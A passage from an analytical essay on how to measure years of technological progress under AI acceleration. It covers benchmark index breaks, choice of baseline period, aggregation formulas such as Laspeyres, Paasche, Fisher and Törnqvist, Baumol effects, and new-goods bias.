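Even here the objection is weaker against a sudden change of pace than against a gradual one. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 120 and by 20 points a year after that. A smooth rescaling, such as taking logarithms, multiplies the pace by almost the same factor just below 120 as just above it, so the pace still doubles at the break. (The figure of 1.7 came from comparing averages over whole years.) Only a rescaling with a kink at 120 could remove the break.

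Lewis thinks the AI indexes may contain such a kink. Tests released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many involve mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. METR's time horizon shows a similar break in 2024, which Epoch AI cites as consistent with the one in its own index. But METR built its task set by joining a group of short tasks to a group of longer ones, and the break falls near the join. The two measures may therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

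In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four metrics it examined. The exception was an index built from a single programming test, WeirdML V2, where one straight line fitted the whole period best. Lewis would expect this, since nobody had been adding newer tests to the index. Epoch AI instead suggests that it happened because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break.

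No one has shown that the break was sudden, either. Epoch AI compared a line with one bend against a straight line, and the bent line scored better in about 90% of resampled datasets on one standard criterion and about 80% on another. It did not try a smooth exponential curve. If the true path is a smooth curve, some smooth rescaling will straighten it, and whether AI has accelerated will depend on the choice of scale. Comparing the bent line with an exponential curve would be easy and seems the most useful next test.

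### Which years to use as the baseline

Even with a perfect scale, the analyst has to choose which period sets the normal pace, and for the economy as a whole that choice can change the answer threefold. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) estimates that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, when electricity, cars and modern chemicals spread through the economy, and by about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Productivity would take about 37 years to double at the earlier rate and nearly 110 at the later one.

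The choice of baseline also determines how bold a forecast is. A century of progress in a decade requires TFP to grow by about 21% a year if the normal century resembles 1920 to 1970, and by less than 7% a year if it resembles the period since. The higher rate would be unlike anything in the history of a large economy, while the lower one would be very fast but much less unusual. The baseline rate is therefore the most important number to include in a forecast of "a century" of progress.

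Epoch AI's public index has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its frontier has risen by about 14.2 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with about 6.4 points a year for the conventional models before them.

| Baseline period | Points in one baseline year | Baseline years in one recent year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
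| All leading models, March 2023 to June 2026 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

The rounded figures give 2.3 for the top row. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used data up to December 2025 and estimated the date of the break from the data, as 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, a rate multiple of 1.85 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

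So someone who sees reasoning models as part of the ordinary course of research will say that a recent year contains one year of progress, while someone who sees them as a departure from it will say more than two. Both are reading the data correctly, but they disagree about what would have happened anyway. Which baseline to use depends on what the claim is for. If the aim is to isolate the effect of AI doing research, reasoning models belong in the baseline to the extent that people invented them without much help from AI.

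METR's baseline period for its overall judgement, March 2024 to October 2025, begins almost exactly where Epoch AI's earlier analysis placed the break, so METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with an already fast one. If Anthropic's models had followed the same path as the public frontier, a pace 1.9 times that of 2024–25 would be about three and a half times the pace before April 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the baseline includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

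Averages are the usual choice of baseline. In a thought experiment about physical technology, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) measures future years against the average pace in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics over about the last 20 years. Anthropic's safety policy instead uses the fastest sustained past rate, which makes the threshold harder to cross. An average suits a claim about how much the world is changing. The fastest past rate is better for showing that something new is happening, because a field can beat its average just by having a good year. But the fastest rate must be measured over a minimum length of time, because almost any series has some short stretch in which it rose very quickly.

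Recent history offers several possible baselines. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. A year at the 2025 pace was therefore equivalent to about 1.4 years at the 2024 pace, or 1.6 at the long-run pace.

The baseline needs a fixed date, because a baseline that moves is worse than any of these. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes predictions of "many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months". The current rate is clear on the day someone writes the phrase, but if each new forecast resets it, a field that doubles its speed and stays there will show a rate multiple of 2 in the first year and 1 in every later year, although it is still moving twice as fast as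 it used to.

### The recent period needs a rule too

The current rate is usually noisier than the baseline rate because it covers less time. When Anthropic analysed the jump to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it estimated a speedup of 1.86 times if the new period began with Opus 4.5 in November, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6 in February, using the same scores in both cases. Starting in February leaves about two months of data for estimating a yearly rate.

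An index of the best model so far also moves in jumps, whenever a company releases a better one. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 150.3 in early October 2025 to 162.5 in early June 2026. That is 18 points a year measured up to the June release, but 13.5 measured up to 1 September, because no later model had beaten that score by then. Analysts usually address this by fitting a line through several releases, as Epoch AI does, though the end date still affects the result somewhat when there are few releases.

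Companies also hold models back, so a level may become public months after someone reached it. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Those models are part of the company's progress, but an analyst who dates old models by public release and new ones by internal completion will overstate the acceleration, because only the old models' dates include the usual release delay. Both halves of the comparison should use the same kind of date.

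### A baseline that slows down

All of these baselines assume that the old pace would have continued, but progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Cotra notes that, before AI contributed much, AI companies kept their pace steady by hiring more researchers and adding computing power.

The idea production function shows by how much. Suppose research effort used to grow at a rate n and then stays constant for t years. Measured in years at the old, steady pace, the progress made in that time is

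$$Y = \frac{\ln(1+\lambda n t)}{\lambda n}$$

where λ is again the exponent for crowding among researchers. If n is 4% and λ is 1, a century of constant effort yields only 40 years of progress at the old pace. If λ is 0.5 it yields 55.

The number of years a forecast implies depends heavily on the baseline. With λ at 1, a decade of effort growing by 40% a year contains as much research as 134 years of constant effort at today's level, but is worth only about 46 years at the old pace. So a prediction of "a century in a decade" would come true on the constant-effort baseline and fall short by more than half at the old pace.

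## Adding up fields that speed up unequally

Mathematics may advance many times faster than usual while construction and nursing keep roughly their usual pace, so the number of years of progress estimated for technology as a whole depends on how much weight each field gets. Economists call this the *index-number problem*. The choice of weights hardly matters when all fields grow at similar rates, but it can change the answer sixfold when one field grows enormously.

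### Four totals for one software boom

Suppose every part of an economy, including software, normally grows by 2% a year, and software accounts for 10% of spending. Now suppose that in one year the quantity of software rises 11-fold while everything else grows by 2%. If buyers still spend 10% of their money on software at the end of the year, its price relative to other goods must have fallen by a factor of about 10.8.

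Let x_i be the factor by which the quantity of good i rises, and let s_i^0 and s_i^1 be its shares of spending in the first and second year. Four standard formulas for the growth of the total, named Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist after the people who proposed them, are

$$Q_L=\sum_i s_i^0 x_i,\qquad Q_P=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^1/x_i},\qquad Q_F=\sqrt{Q_L Q_P},\qquad Q_T=\prod_i x_i^{(s_i^0+s_i^1)/2}$$

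| Index | Calculation | Growth factor | Baseline years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1.02 | 2.02 | 35 |
| Fisher | √(2.02 × 1.12) | 1.50 | 21 |
| Törnqvist | 11^0.1 × 1.02^0.9 | 1.29 | 13 |
| Paasche | 1 / (0.1/11 + 0.9/1.02) | 1.12 | 6 |

The Laspeyres index uses first-year prices, and the Paasche index uses second-year prices. In a $100 economy where buyers spend $10 on software, extra software equal to ten times the original amount adds $100 at first-year prices, so the Laspeyres index roughly doubles. If total spending is still $100 in the second year, the same extra software costs only about $9 at second-year prices, so it raises the Paasche index only slightly. In the earlier example of the clinic, the doubling was a Laspeyres figure and the 53% growth was a Paasche figure. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. The Törnqvist index raises each good's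 growth factor to the power of its average share of spending, then multiplies the results together.

### The tastes behind each formula

In the economic theory of index numbers, the *true* growth factor is the factor by which all of the first year's purchases would have to rise to make buyers as well off as in the second year. It depends on how much buyers value the extra software. Normally each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before, so the old price overstates the value of the extra units and the new price understates it.

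*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) shows that the true factor lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres figures if tastes stay the same and are *homothetic*, meaning that a buyer whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. So with prices and quantities for only two dates, the software boom could equal anywhere from 6 to 35 baseline years.

The Laspeyres figure is right for buyers who regard a dollar's worth of software, at the old prices, as a perfect substitute for a dollar's worth of anything else, however much software they already have. Such buyers would spend all their money on software once it became cheaper. The Paasche figure, which divides the growth of spending by the change in the price of a fixed first-year basket, suits buyers who always want goods in the same proportions. They would never buy 11 times as much software with only 2% more of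 everything else. The buyers in the example therefore fit neither type exactly.

Diewert calls the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes *superlative*. Each is exactly right for a family of tastes that can closely imitate any homothetic tastes, as long as prices and quantities don't move far. Within that range, the superlative indexes, of which there are infinitely many, nearly agree, and Diewert says the choice between them usually matters little in practice. But an 11-fold rise is far outside the range. Törnqvist gives 13 baseline years, Walsh (another superlative index) gives 15, and Fisher gives 21.

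The Törnqvist figure is right if buyers spend 10% of their money on software whatever its price. This is the simplest reading of the example, and economists call such tastes *Cobb–Douglas*. Tastes that make the Fisher figure exactly right could produce the same data, but they are odd. Software would have to rise to about 20% of spending when it was five times as plentiful relative to other goods, then fall back to 10% by the end of the year. If it became about 13 times as plentiful, buyers would place no value on having more.

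An analyst who has data from the middle of the year can check which of these happened.

### Updating the weights

Statisticians use data from in between by *chaining*, which means computing growth over short periods, updating the weights each time, and multiplying the results together. If the periods become infinitely short, the result is the *Divisia index*, whose growth rate at each moment is

$$\frac{d\ln Q}{dt}=\sum_i s_i(t)\,g_i(t)$$

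where g_i is the growth rate of good i. It is a theoretical ideal, and Brookings (2018) describes chained indexes as the practical approximation to it.

If software grows at a steady rate through the year and its share stays at 10%, monthly chaining gives 14 baseline years with the Laspeyres formula, 12 with Paasche, and 13 with either Fisher or Törnqvist. The range narrows from 6–35 to 12–14 because prices change much less in a month than in a year. So the choice of formula matters far less than having frequent data.

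The opposite mistake is to keep the weights fixed for a long time. The US government did this for its GDP figures until 1996, when it changed to a chained Fisher index. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that the economy grew in 1998 by 4.5% at fixed 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Most of the difference comes from goods such as computers, which were so expensive in 1970 that fixed 1970 prices give every later computer a very large weight.

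Fixed weights can also make steady progress look like acceleration. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (FRBSF Economic Letter, 2002) gives the example of an economy that makes 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If buyers initially spend half their money on each, output at first-year prices grows by 5% in the first year but by about 9% a year after 25 years. Each industry's growth rate is unchanged, but computers, still valued at an outdated first-year price, have come to dominate the total.

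The parts of a chained index don't add up to the whole, so AI can't be removed from a growth figure by simple subtraction. Whelan warns against subtracting real computer output from real GDP, because this understates growth in the rest of the economy. For the US in 1996–98, it suggests that the rest grew by only 2.1% a year, when the whole economy grew by 3.8%. The better method is to treat the growth of the whole as an average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of current spending, and solve for the growth rate of the rest.

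### When spending moves to the slow fields

In the example so far, software has become much cheaper without losing any of its share of spending. Suppose instead that people have limited use for more software, and its share falls from 10% to about 1% by the end of the year. This happens if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is one half. The quantities are the same as before.

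| Index | Share stays at 10% | Share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 35 | 35 |
| Fisher | 21 | 18 |
| Törnqvist | 13 | 8 |
| Paasche | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chained, very short periods | 13 | 6 |

The last row is the true figure in both columns, provided that tastes haven't changed. The Laspeyres figure is the same in both, because it only uses shares from before the boom. The Fisher index is three times the true figure in the second column, although the US government uses this formula. It would work well if statisticians chained it monthly.

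The first year's 11-fold rise in the quantity of software is worth 5.8 baseline years of progress, and even unlimited software would have been worth only 6.3. After the 11-fold rise, the economy is short of everything except software, so another 11-fold rise the following year produces only about 1.5 baseline years, one of which would have happened anyway.

This is the *Baumol effect*. Goods whose production improves quickly become cheap, spending moves to the ones that improve slowly, and overall growth depends more and more on the slow sectors. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found this pattern in US industries between 1948 and 2001. Compared with other industries, stagnant ones had rising prices and falling real output, and the shift in spending towards them lowered overall productivity growth. The effect requires that buyers cannot easily replace slow-improving goods with fast-improving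 ones. If they could, spending would move towards the fast sector and overall growth would speed up.

Computers have followed Baumol's pattern since about 2000. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. They take this as evidence that the tasks in production complement one another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The same can happen within a single field. In AI research, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that AI improves least become a growing share of costs and eventually determine how fast the research goes.

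Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small rise in one industry's productivity raises total productivity by the size of the rise multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Economists use this result, *Hulten's theorem*, as a shortcut for estimating how much an industry adds to total productivity growth. The calculation needs no separate adjustment for how essential the industry seems, because its sales already reflect what buyers will pay for its output.

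The theorem is convenient for AI because it needs only two numbers. For example, Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that spending on AI computing is about $250 billion a year and US capacity is growing by more than 200% a year. If that spending is about 0.8% of US GDP, a tripling of capacity adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth, or a little under half a year of progress at a baseline of 2% a year. This counts only the computing power, not better algorithms or anything people do with the results.

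But a tripling is not a small change, and Hulten's theorem is exact only for small ones. Applied to the software boom, with each sector's inputs held fixed, it gives 13 baseline years whether software keeps its share or loses it, since the share starts at 10% in both cases. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, add a correction for the way an industry's sales share changes as the shock proceeds:

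$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda\,\Delta\ln A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln A}\,(\Delta \ln A)^2$$

Here Y is total output, A is the industry's productivity and λ is its sales share. For a past shock, this amounts to using the average of the industry's sales shares before and after the shock.

The correction is large for oil, which the rest of the economy cannot easily replace. Spending on oil rose from about 2% of world output in 1970 to about 7.5% in 1979–80, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. The average of the two is 4.75%, so the damage was well over twice what the 1970 share implied. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the correction almost triples the effect of the 1970s oil shocks. Just as a lack of substitutes makes an oil shortage worse, it makes a glut of software less valuable. Baqaee and Farhi also find that the Baumol effect reduced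 cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

For a shock as large as the software boom, even the corrected formula is rough. Using the average of the two shares gives 8 baseline years instead of the true 6. A forecaster can't observe the later share and might extrapolate it from how fast the share falls at the start, which in this example would leave only about 0.2 baseline years. A forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy therefore has to project how AI's share of spending will change, and nobody knows yet whether cheaper AI will make people spend more or less on it in total.

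### The order of events and changing tastes

A chained index can also give different results for the same starting point and end point, depending on the order in which things happened in between, and more data won't fix this.

Suppose medicine is 10% of spending, and a software boom makes people rich enough to spend 20% on it. Tripling the quantity of medicine then adds about 11 baseline years. If the medical advance had come first, when medicine's share was still 10%, it would have added only about 5.5. The two histories end with the same quantities of both goods but different total baseline years, as long as the medical advance has no similar effect on software's share.

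*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more extreme example. An economy makes only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year once there are enough of them to matter. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1% even though they are better off than with food alone. If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls. The economy ends up with exactly as much food as if nobody had invented quartets, but a lower real GDP.

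This *path dependence* disappears if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that at given prices people divide their spending the same way whatever their income. In reality, a starving person spends a much larger share of income on basic food than a billionaire does. Trammell concludes that real GDP is a good guide to prosperity across countries or across decades, but a weak guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better. Forecasters make that second comparison when they choose a baseline without AI.

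A related problem, *chain drift*, arises when prices bounce up and down. Suppose detergent is normally 10% of a shop's sales. One week the shop halves the price, customers stock up, and detergent rises to 40% of sales. The next week the price returns to normal and the share drops to 2%, because customers still have detergent at home, before returning to 10% the week after. A weekly chained Törnqvist price index ends up 2.7% lower than it started, although every price is the same as before. With twelve such sales a year, the index would fall by 28%, and if the shop's revenue stayed flat, its real sales would seem to have grown by about 17 baseline years of progress.

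The same thing happens in real supermarket data. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* examines sales records from shop tills (scanner data) for 19 categories of goods. The choice of period length changed the chained results by between 0.28% and 29.73% for a superlative index, and by between about 15% and 46,000% for another type of index. Even monthly periods were too short to remove the drift.

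So an analyst should chain often when prices and quantities follow a trend, and less often when they fluctuate. AI services may do both, with prices falling steeply over the long run and buyers switching suddenly between suppliers. Diewert's *Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indices* (2021) recommends *multilateral* indexes, which compare many periods at once instead of linking each period only to the one before. The usual method compares two dates through every other date in the data and averages the results, so the index shows no change if prices and quantities return to their old levels.

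Changes in taste are harder to handle, because the index is supposed to measure how well off people are by their own standards, and those standards have changed. In *Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks*, Redding and Weinstein (2019) treat a stronger liking for a good as if its price had fallen, since each dollar spent on it now gives more satisfaction. They argue that standard price indexes, which ignore this, overstate the rise in the cost of living and understate progress. They estimate the error at around 0.4 percentage points a year in household purchase data, which is a fifth of a baseline year.

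This approach compares satisfaction under two different sets of tastes, and it is not obvious what makes the two amounts comparable. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, avoid this problem by judging both dates by one set of tastes. They ask how much richer people would have had to be at the earlier date to be as well off as they are now.

Their method can change an answer considerably. Suppose software again falls from 10% to 1% of spending during the boom, but this time because people lose interest in it. With unchanged tastes, they would have kept its share constant. The year is worth 13.0 baseline years by their old tastes but only 2.2 by their new ones, because they now care little about software. A chained index, which averages the shares along the way, gives about 7.6 if the share falls steadily. The move away from software therefore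 lowers the chained figure by 5.4 years and the figure based on new tastes by 10.8, exactly twice as much. This is why Baqaee and Burstein find that the Baumol effect matters twice as much for welfare when the shift in spending comes from rising incomes or changing tastes rather than changing prices.

The same quantities and shares are therefore consistent with 2, 6 or 13 baseline years, depending on why people changed what they bought. Spending figures alone aren't enough to determine the reason, but surveys or comparisons between places where prices changed by different amounts could help.

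### Reporting years field by field

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by reporting each field separately. For the software boom, this gives a two-row table, with 121 baseline years for software and 1 for everything else.

Each row needs its own baseline growth rate. The rates that Jones and Tonetti compiled for US industries, mostly for 1987 to 2017, show how much baselines differ.

| Industry | TFP growth in a baseline year | Baseline years in a doubling |
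|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 5 |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 21 |
| Software and publishing | 1.8% | 39 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 41 |
| Retail | 1.7% | 41 |
| All private business | 1.2% | 58 |

If productivity doubled in each of these industries over a decade, retail would have made 41 years of progress in that time, while computer makers would have made less than ten.

When every field has the same baseline growth rate, the single Törnqvist figure is the average of the rows weighted by spending share: 0.1 × 121 + 0.9 × 1 = 13. When the rates differ, each row's weight is proportional to its spending share multiplied by its baseline growth rate. If software normally grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, the boom would amount to 13 years of progress in software and 7 overall, and software would have about half the weight despite being a tenth of spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse's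 average over all fields also depends on such weights.

Trammell also prefers several measures to one, each chosen to suit the question. Energy use would show how quickly people are consuming the resources available to them, and a measure built from interest rates and the value people place on survival would show how well off they are. Trammell tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, reasoning that people's spending roughly follows their attention.

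A table can rank two periods only if every field moved faster in one than in the other. A government can't use it to check whether progress as a whole has passed some limit. The table also depends on how the analyst divides the fields, since splitting software into games, office tools and programming tools turns one row with a very high figure into three. Readers are likely to average the rows with equal weights, which in the example would give 61 years, far more than any of the formulas give.

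If a report lists each field's years of progress with its share of spending at both dates, readers can calculate a total and see how much it depends on the weights. This works for software and medicine, but pure mathematics is hardly ever sold, so its weight would have to come from another source, such as research budgets or a survey.

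## Counting goods that did not exist before

Every formula for combining fields needs each good's price or quantity at both dates. A good that nobody could buy at the earlier date has no earlier price, and its earlier quantity is zero, so neither gives a usable ratio. Statisticians usually leave such a good out of the comparison when it first appears and track its price from then on. The index therefore omits what buyers gained from the good's arrival, an error economists call *new-goods bias*.

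Suppose a household spends $10,000 in each of two years. In the second year a new device goes on sale, and the household spends $1,000 on it and $9,000 on its usual goods, whose prices have not changed. Spending and the price index are both flat, so measured real consumption is flat too. But the household could have kept buying exactly what it bought before and preferred the device, so it is better off by some amount that the index does not measure.

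If the price of the device halves in the third year, a chained index includes the fall, so the size of the error depends on the launch price. A device that starts out so expensive that almost nobody wants it causes hardly any bias if statisticians track it from the start, because the index then captures every later price cut. Trammell notes that the problem is worst when a good is free from its first day, as software often is.

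### Reservation prices

In 1940, the British economist John Hicks proposed filling in the missing price by pretending that the good was on sale at the earlier date, at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Economists call this the *reservation price* or virtual price. With it, the ordinary formulas work, and the new good looks like an old one whose price has dropped steeply. But nobody ever pays a reservation price, so the analyst has to estimate a demand curve from the prices people did pay and extend it to the point where sales reach zero.

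*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) estimates how much buyers gained from Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. This was a demanding test because the company already sold two similar cereals, so the new one might have added almost nothing. Hausman used sales records from several cities to estimate how demand for each brand responded to its own price and its rivals' prices. The new cereal sold for $3.48 on average, and its estimated reservation price was $7.14. Buyers gained about $78 million a year, or 31 cents per American.

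Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. Hausman reasoned that if all of them had reservation prices of about twice their actual prices, the official price index for cereal was about 25% too high. He reached this rough figure by counting the full gap between the two prices as a gain on every box, but only the keenest buyer would have paid close to $7.14. If the demand curve is straight, or bows inwards as economists usually assume, the average gain per box is at most half the gap. A correction of 12% or less would fit the method better.

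Hausman makes a different deduction, for price rises on the existing brands. Before the launch, General Mills lost customers to other companies when it raised the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios. Afterwards some of those customers switched to its own new brand, so it lost less by raising prices. He estimates that this let the company raise its markup over cost by about 3% on Honey-Nut Cheerios and by a fraction of a per cent on regular Cheerios. Together the two price rises cut the buyers' gain by about 15%.

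His later work on mobile phones dealt with a good that changed more lives. Americans could buy mobile phone service from 1983, but the consumer price index left it out until 1998. Hausman estimated that the omission made the telecommunications index rise more than two percentage points a year too fast. Much of that error came from the delay, since the index also missed fifteen years of falling prices.

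Critics say these estimates depend too much on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Cereal prices in Hausman's data varied by about 50%, and nobody was charged $7.14, so the data give little evidence about the part of the curve that determines the answer. A straight line drawn from the observed price gives a reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94. This is a lower bound if the true curve bows inwards, and it still leaves buyers with a sizeable gain. When Hausman instead assumed that every pair of cereals was equally easy to substitute, the gain was about three times his main estimate.

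### Feenstra's correction

That assumption of equal substitutability removes the need for a reservation price. In 1994 Robert Feenstra showed that the analyst then needs only two numbers, the share of spending that goes to new goods and the elasticity of substitution.

The reasoning starts with what buyers do. If they move a large share of their spending to new goods, those goods must be worth a lot to them. But if the new goods are close substitutes for the old ones, a small advantage is enough to cause a large move, so the same shift implies a smaller gain. Let e be the cost of reaching some level of satisfaction when buyers can choose from all goods, and c the cost of reaching it when they can buy only the goods that exist at both dates. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ greater than 1, the share of spending λ that stays with the continuing goods is

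$$\lambda = \left(\frac{e}{c}\right)^{\sigma-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = c\,\lambda^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Applying this at both dates and dividing gives the corrected price index:

$$\frac{e_1}{e_0} = P\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

P is an ordinary price index for the continuing goods. λ₁ is the share of later spending that goes to continuing goods rather than new ones, and λ₀ is the share of earlier spending that went to continuing goods rather than ones that have since disappeared. The formula assumes that people's tastes for each good stay the same.

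Suppose 20% of spending goes to goods that are new this year and nothing has disappeared. Goods available in both years then have 80% of spending this year and had 100% last year, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.8. With an elasticity of substitution of 4, the true cost of living is 0.8^(1/3), or about 0.93, of what the index shows, so real consumption is 7.7% higher than measured. With an elasticity of 2, it is 25% higher.

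| Elasticity of substitution | Growth missed | Baseline years missed (at 2% a year) | Baseline years if demand is a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If goods that used to make up 10% of spending vanished in the same year, the missed growth would be 2.0 baseline years with an elasticity of 4 and 5.9 with an elasticity of 2. Counting new goods but ignoring those that disappeared overstates progress, an easy mistake in fields like software, where products come and go quickly.

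The last column of the table uses a straight-line demand curve with the same slope as Feenstra's curve at the observed price, which Hausman suggested as a cautious lower bound. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, prove that it always gives less than half of Feenstra's figure. Feenstra's figure is larger because his curve never reaches zero sales. However high the price, some buyer would still pay it, and the formula counts that buyer's gain.

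Diewert and Feenstra also compared Feenstra's method with a more flexible one, using sales of 19 varieties of frozen orange juice in one shop near Chicago. Feenstra's method gave gains about six times as large. Most of the difference came from the elasticities, since the flexible method estimated that demand for the new varieties was about three times as responsive to price. Correcting a sixfold overstatement would reduce the 11.3 baseline years in the table to about 2. Diewert and Feenstra still think Feenstra's method is the one statistical agencies could realistically use, because the flexible one has too many unknowns to estimate for most sets of goods.

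### How much growth goes missing

The best-known official estimate came from the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reported to the US Senate in 1996. It went through the consumer price index category by category and judged that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 of those points to new products and better versions of existing ones, without separating the two. Much of the estimate was judgement, because careful studies existed for only some categories.

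For their 2010 study, Christian Broda and David Weinstein used barcode records of what tens of thousands of American households bought, and applied Feenstra's correction to the products that appeared and disappeared. An index that allowed for this turnover rose 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a fixed set of goods. A new barcode can mean a new invention or a new size of shampoo bottle, so the accuracy of the result depends on a good estimate of how closely such products substitute for each other. The data also cover only goods with barcodes, which leaves out medical care.

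Some new goods enter the statistics as replacements. When a restaurant closes because a better one has opened nearby, statisticians typically assume that the closed one's prices would have changed in line with those of the surviving restaurants. If the new restaurant is a bigger improvement than any the survivors made, the price index misses the difference. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, reasoned that surviving businesses should then steadily lose market share. Using census data on American businesses outside farming, they estimated that the statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. An earlier version of the work, which added a second method, put the figure at 0.6 points or more and attributed most of it to replacements rather than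 additional varieties.

These estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some gains twice. Individually, they suggest that the statistics miss between a quarter and two fifths of a baseline year every year. They are also averages, and the gains may go mostly to some households. In *The unequal gains from product innovations*, Jaravel (2017) found that the variety of products sold in American shops grew more for richer households between 2004 and 2013. Inflation was 0.65 percentage points a year lower for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000, which Jaravel attributes to companies developing products for customers whose spending is growing. Over nine years, the gap gave the richer group about three more baseline years of progress than the poorer group.

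Free goods need a different method because spending on them is zero, so Feenstra's formula would give them no weight. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people chose between keeping a good and giving it up for a sum of money, with the choices designed so that answering honestly was in each person's interest. The sums people demanded stand in for the missing prices. Counting Facebook adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63 points, almost a third of a baseline year.

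The answers are harder to interpret than those about cereal. A person might demand a lot of money to leave Facebook because their friends are on it, even if the whole group would be just as happy on another service or on none. Each answer also assumes that every other service remains available. If two free services are close substitutes, people will give up either one for little money but would want far more to give up both, so adding the separate answers doesn't give the value of all free goods together. This matters a great deal for AI chatbots, because several companies offer similar ones.

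### The same error in the baseline

These corrections raise the measured growth of an AI boom, but they also raise the growth of the years used as a baseline. Let g be measured growth and b the growth that the statistics miss, both in logarithmic terms. The number of baseline years in one calendar year is then

$$Y=\frac{g_{\text{now}}+b_{\text{now}}}{g_{\text{then}}+b_{\text{then}}}$$

A constant bias does not cancel out. Suppose measured growth used to be 2% and is now 10%.

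| Missed growth then | Missed growth now | Baseline years in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 5.0 |
| 0 points | 1 point | 5.5 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 3.7 |
| 1 point | 5 points | 5.0 |
| 1 point | 10 points | 6.7 |

The second row shows the count when an analyst corrects the AI year but not the baseline. If the bias was the same in both periods, the correct figure is 3.7, lower than the uncorrected one. Correcting for a constant bias always moves the count towards 1. If measured growth had instead slowed from 2% to 1%, correcting for a constant bias of one point would raise the count from 0.5 to 0.67. The correction makes an acceleration look larger only when the bias has grown by a greater factor than measured growth has.

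There is little evidence that the bias has grown recently. Aghion and colleagues found that missing growth did not accelerate much after 2005, so it can't explain why American growth slowed so sharply from then on. But their census data would not show the value of free apps, and the GDP-B estimates suggest that such goods add something. The statistics could have missed larger gains in the early 20th century, when antibiotics, electric light and cars arrived, than at any time since.

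Even a modest bias changes how much growth a forecast implies. If the normal century contained half a percentage point a year of missed growth on top of the measured 2%, packing it into a decade would take growth of about 28% a year, including missed growth, instead of 22%. Faster progress could also make the statistics worse. If statisticians again took fifteen years to include an important new good while progress ran at ten times its normal pace, their index would be 150 baseline years out of date.

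### When no past income is enough

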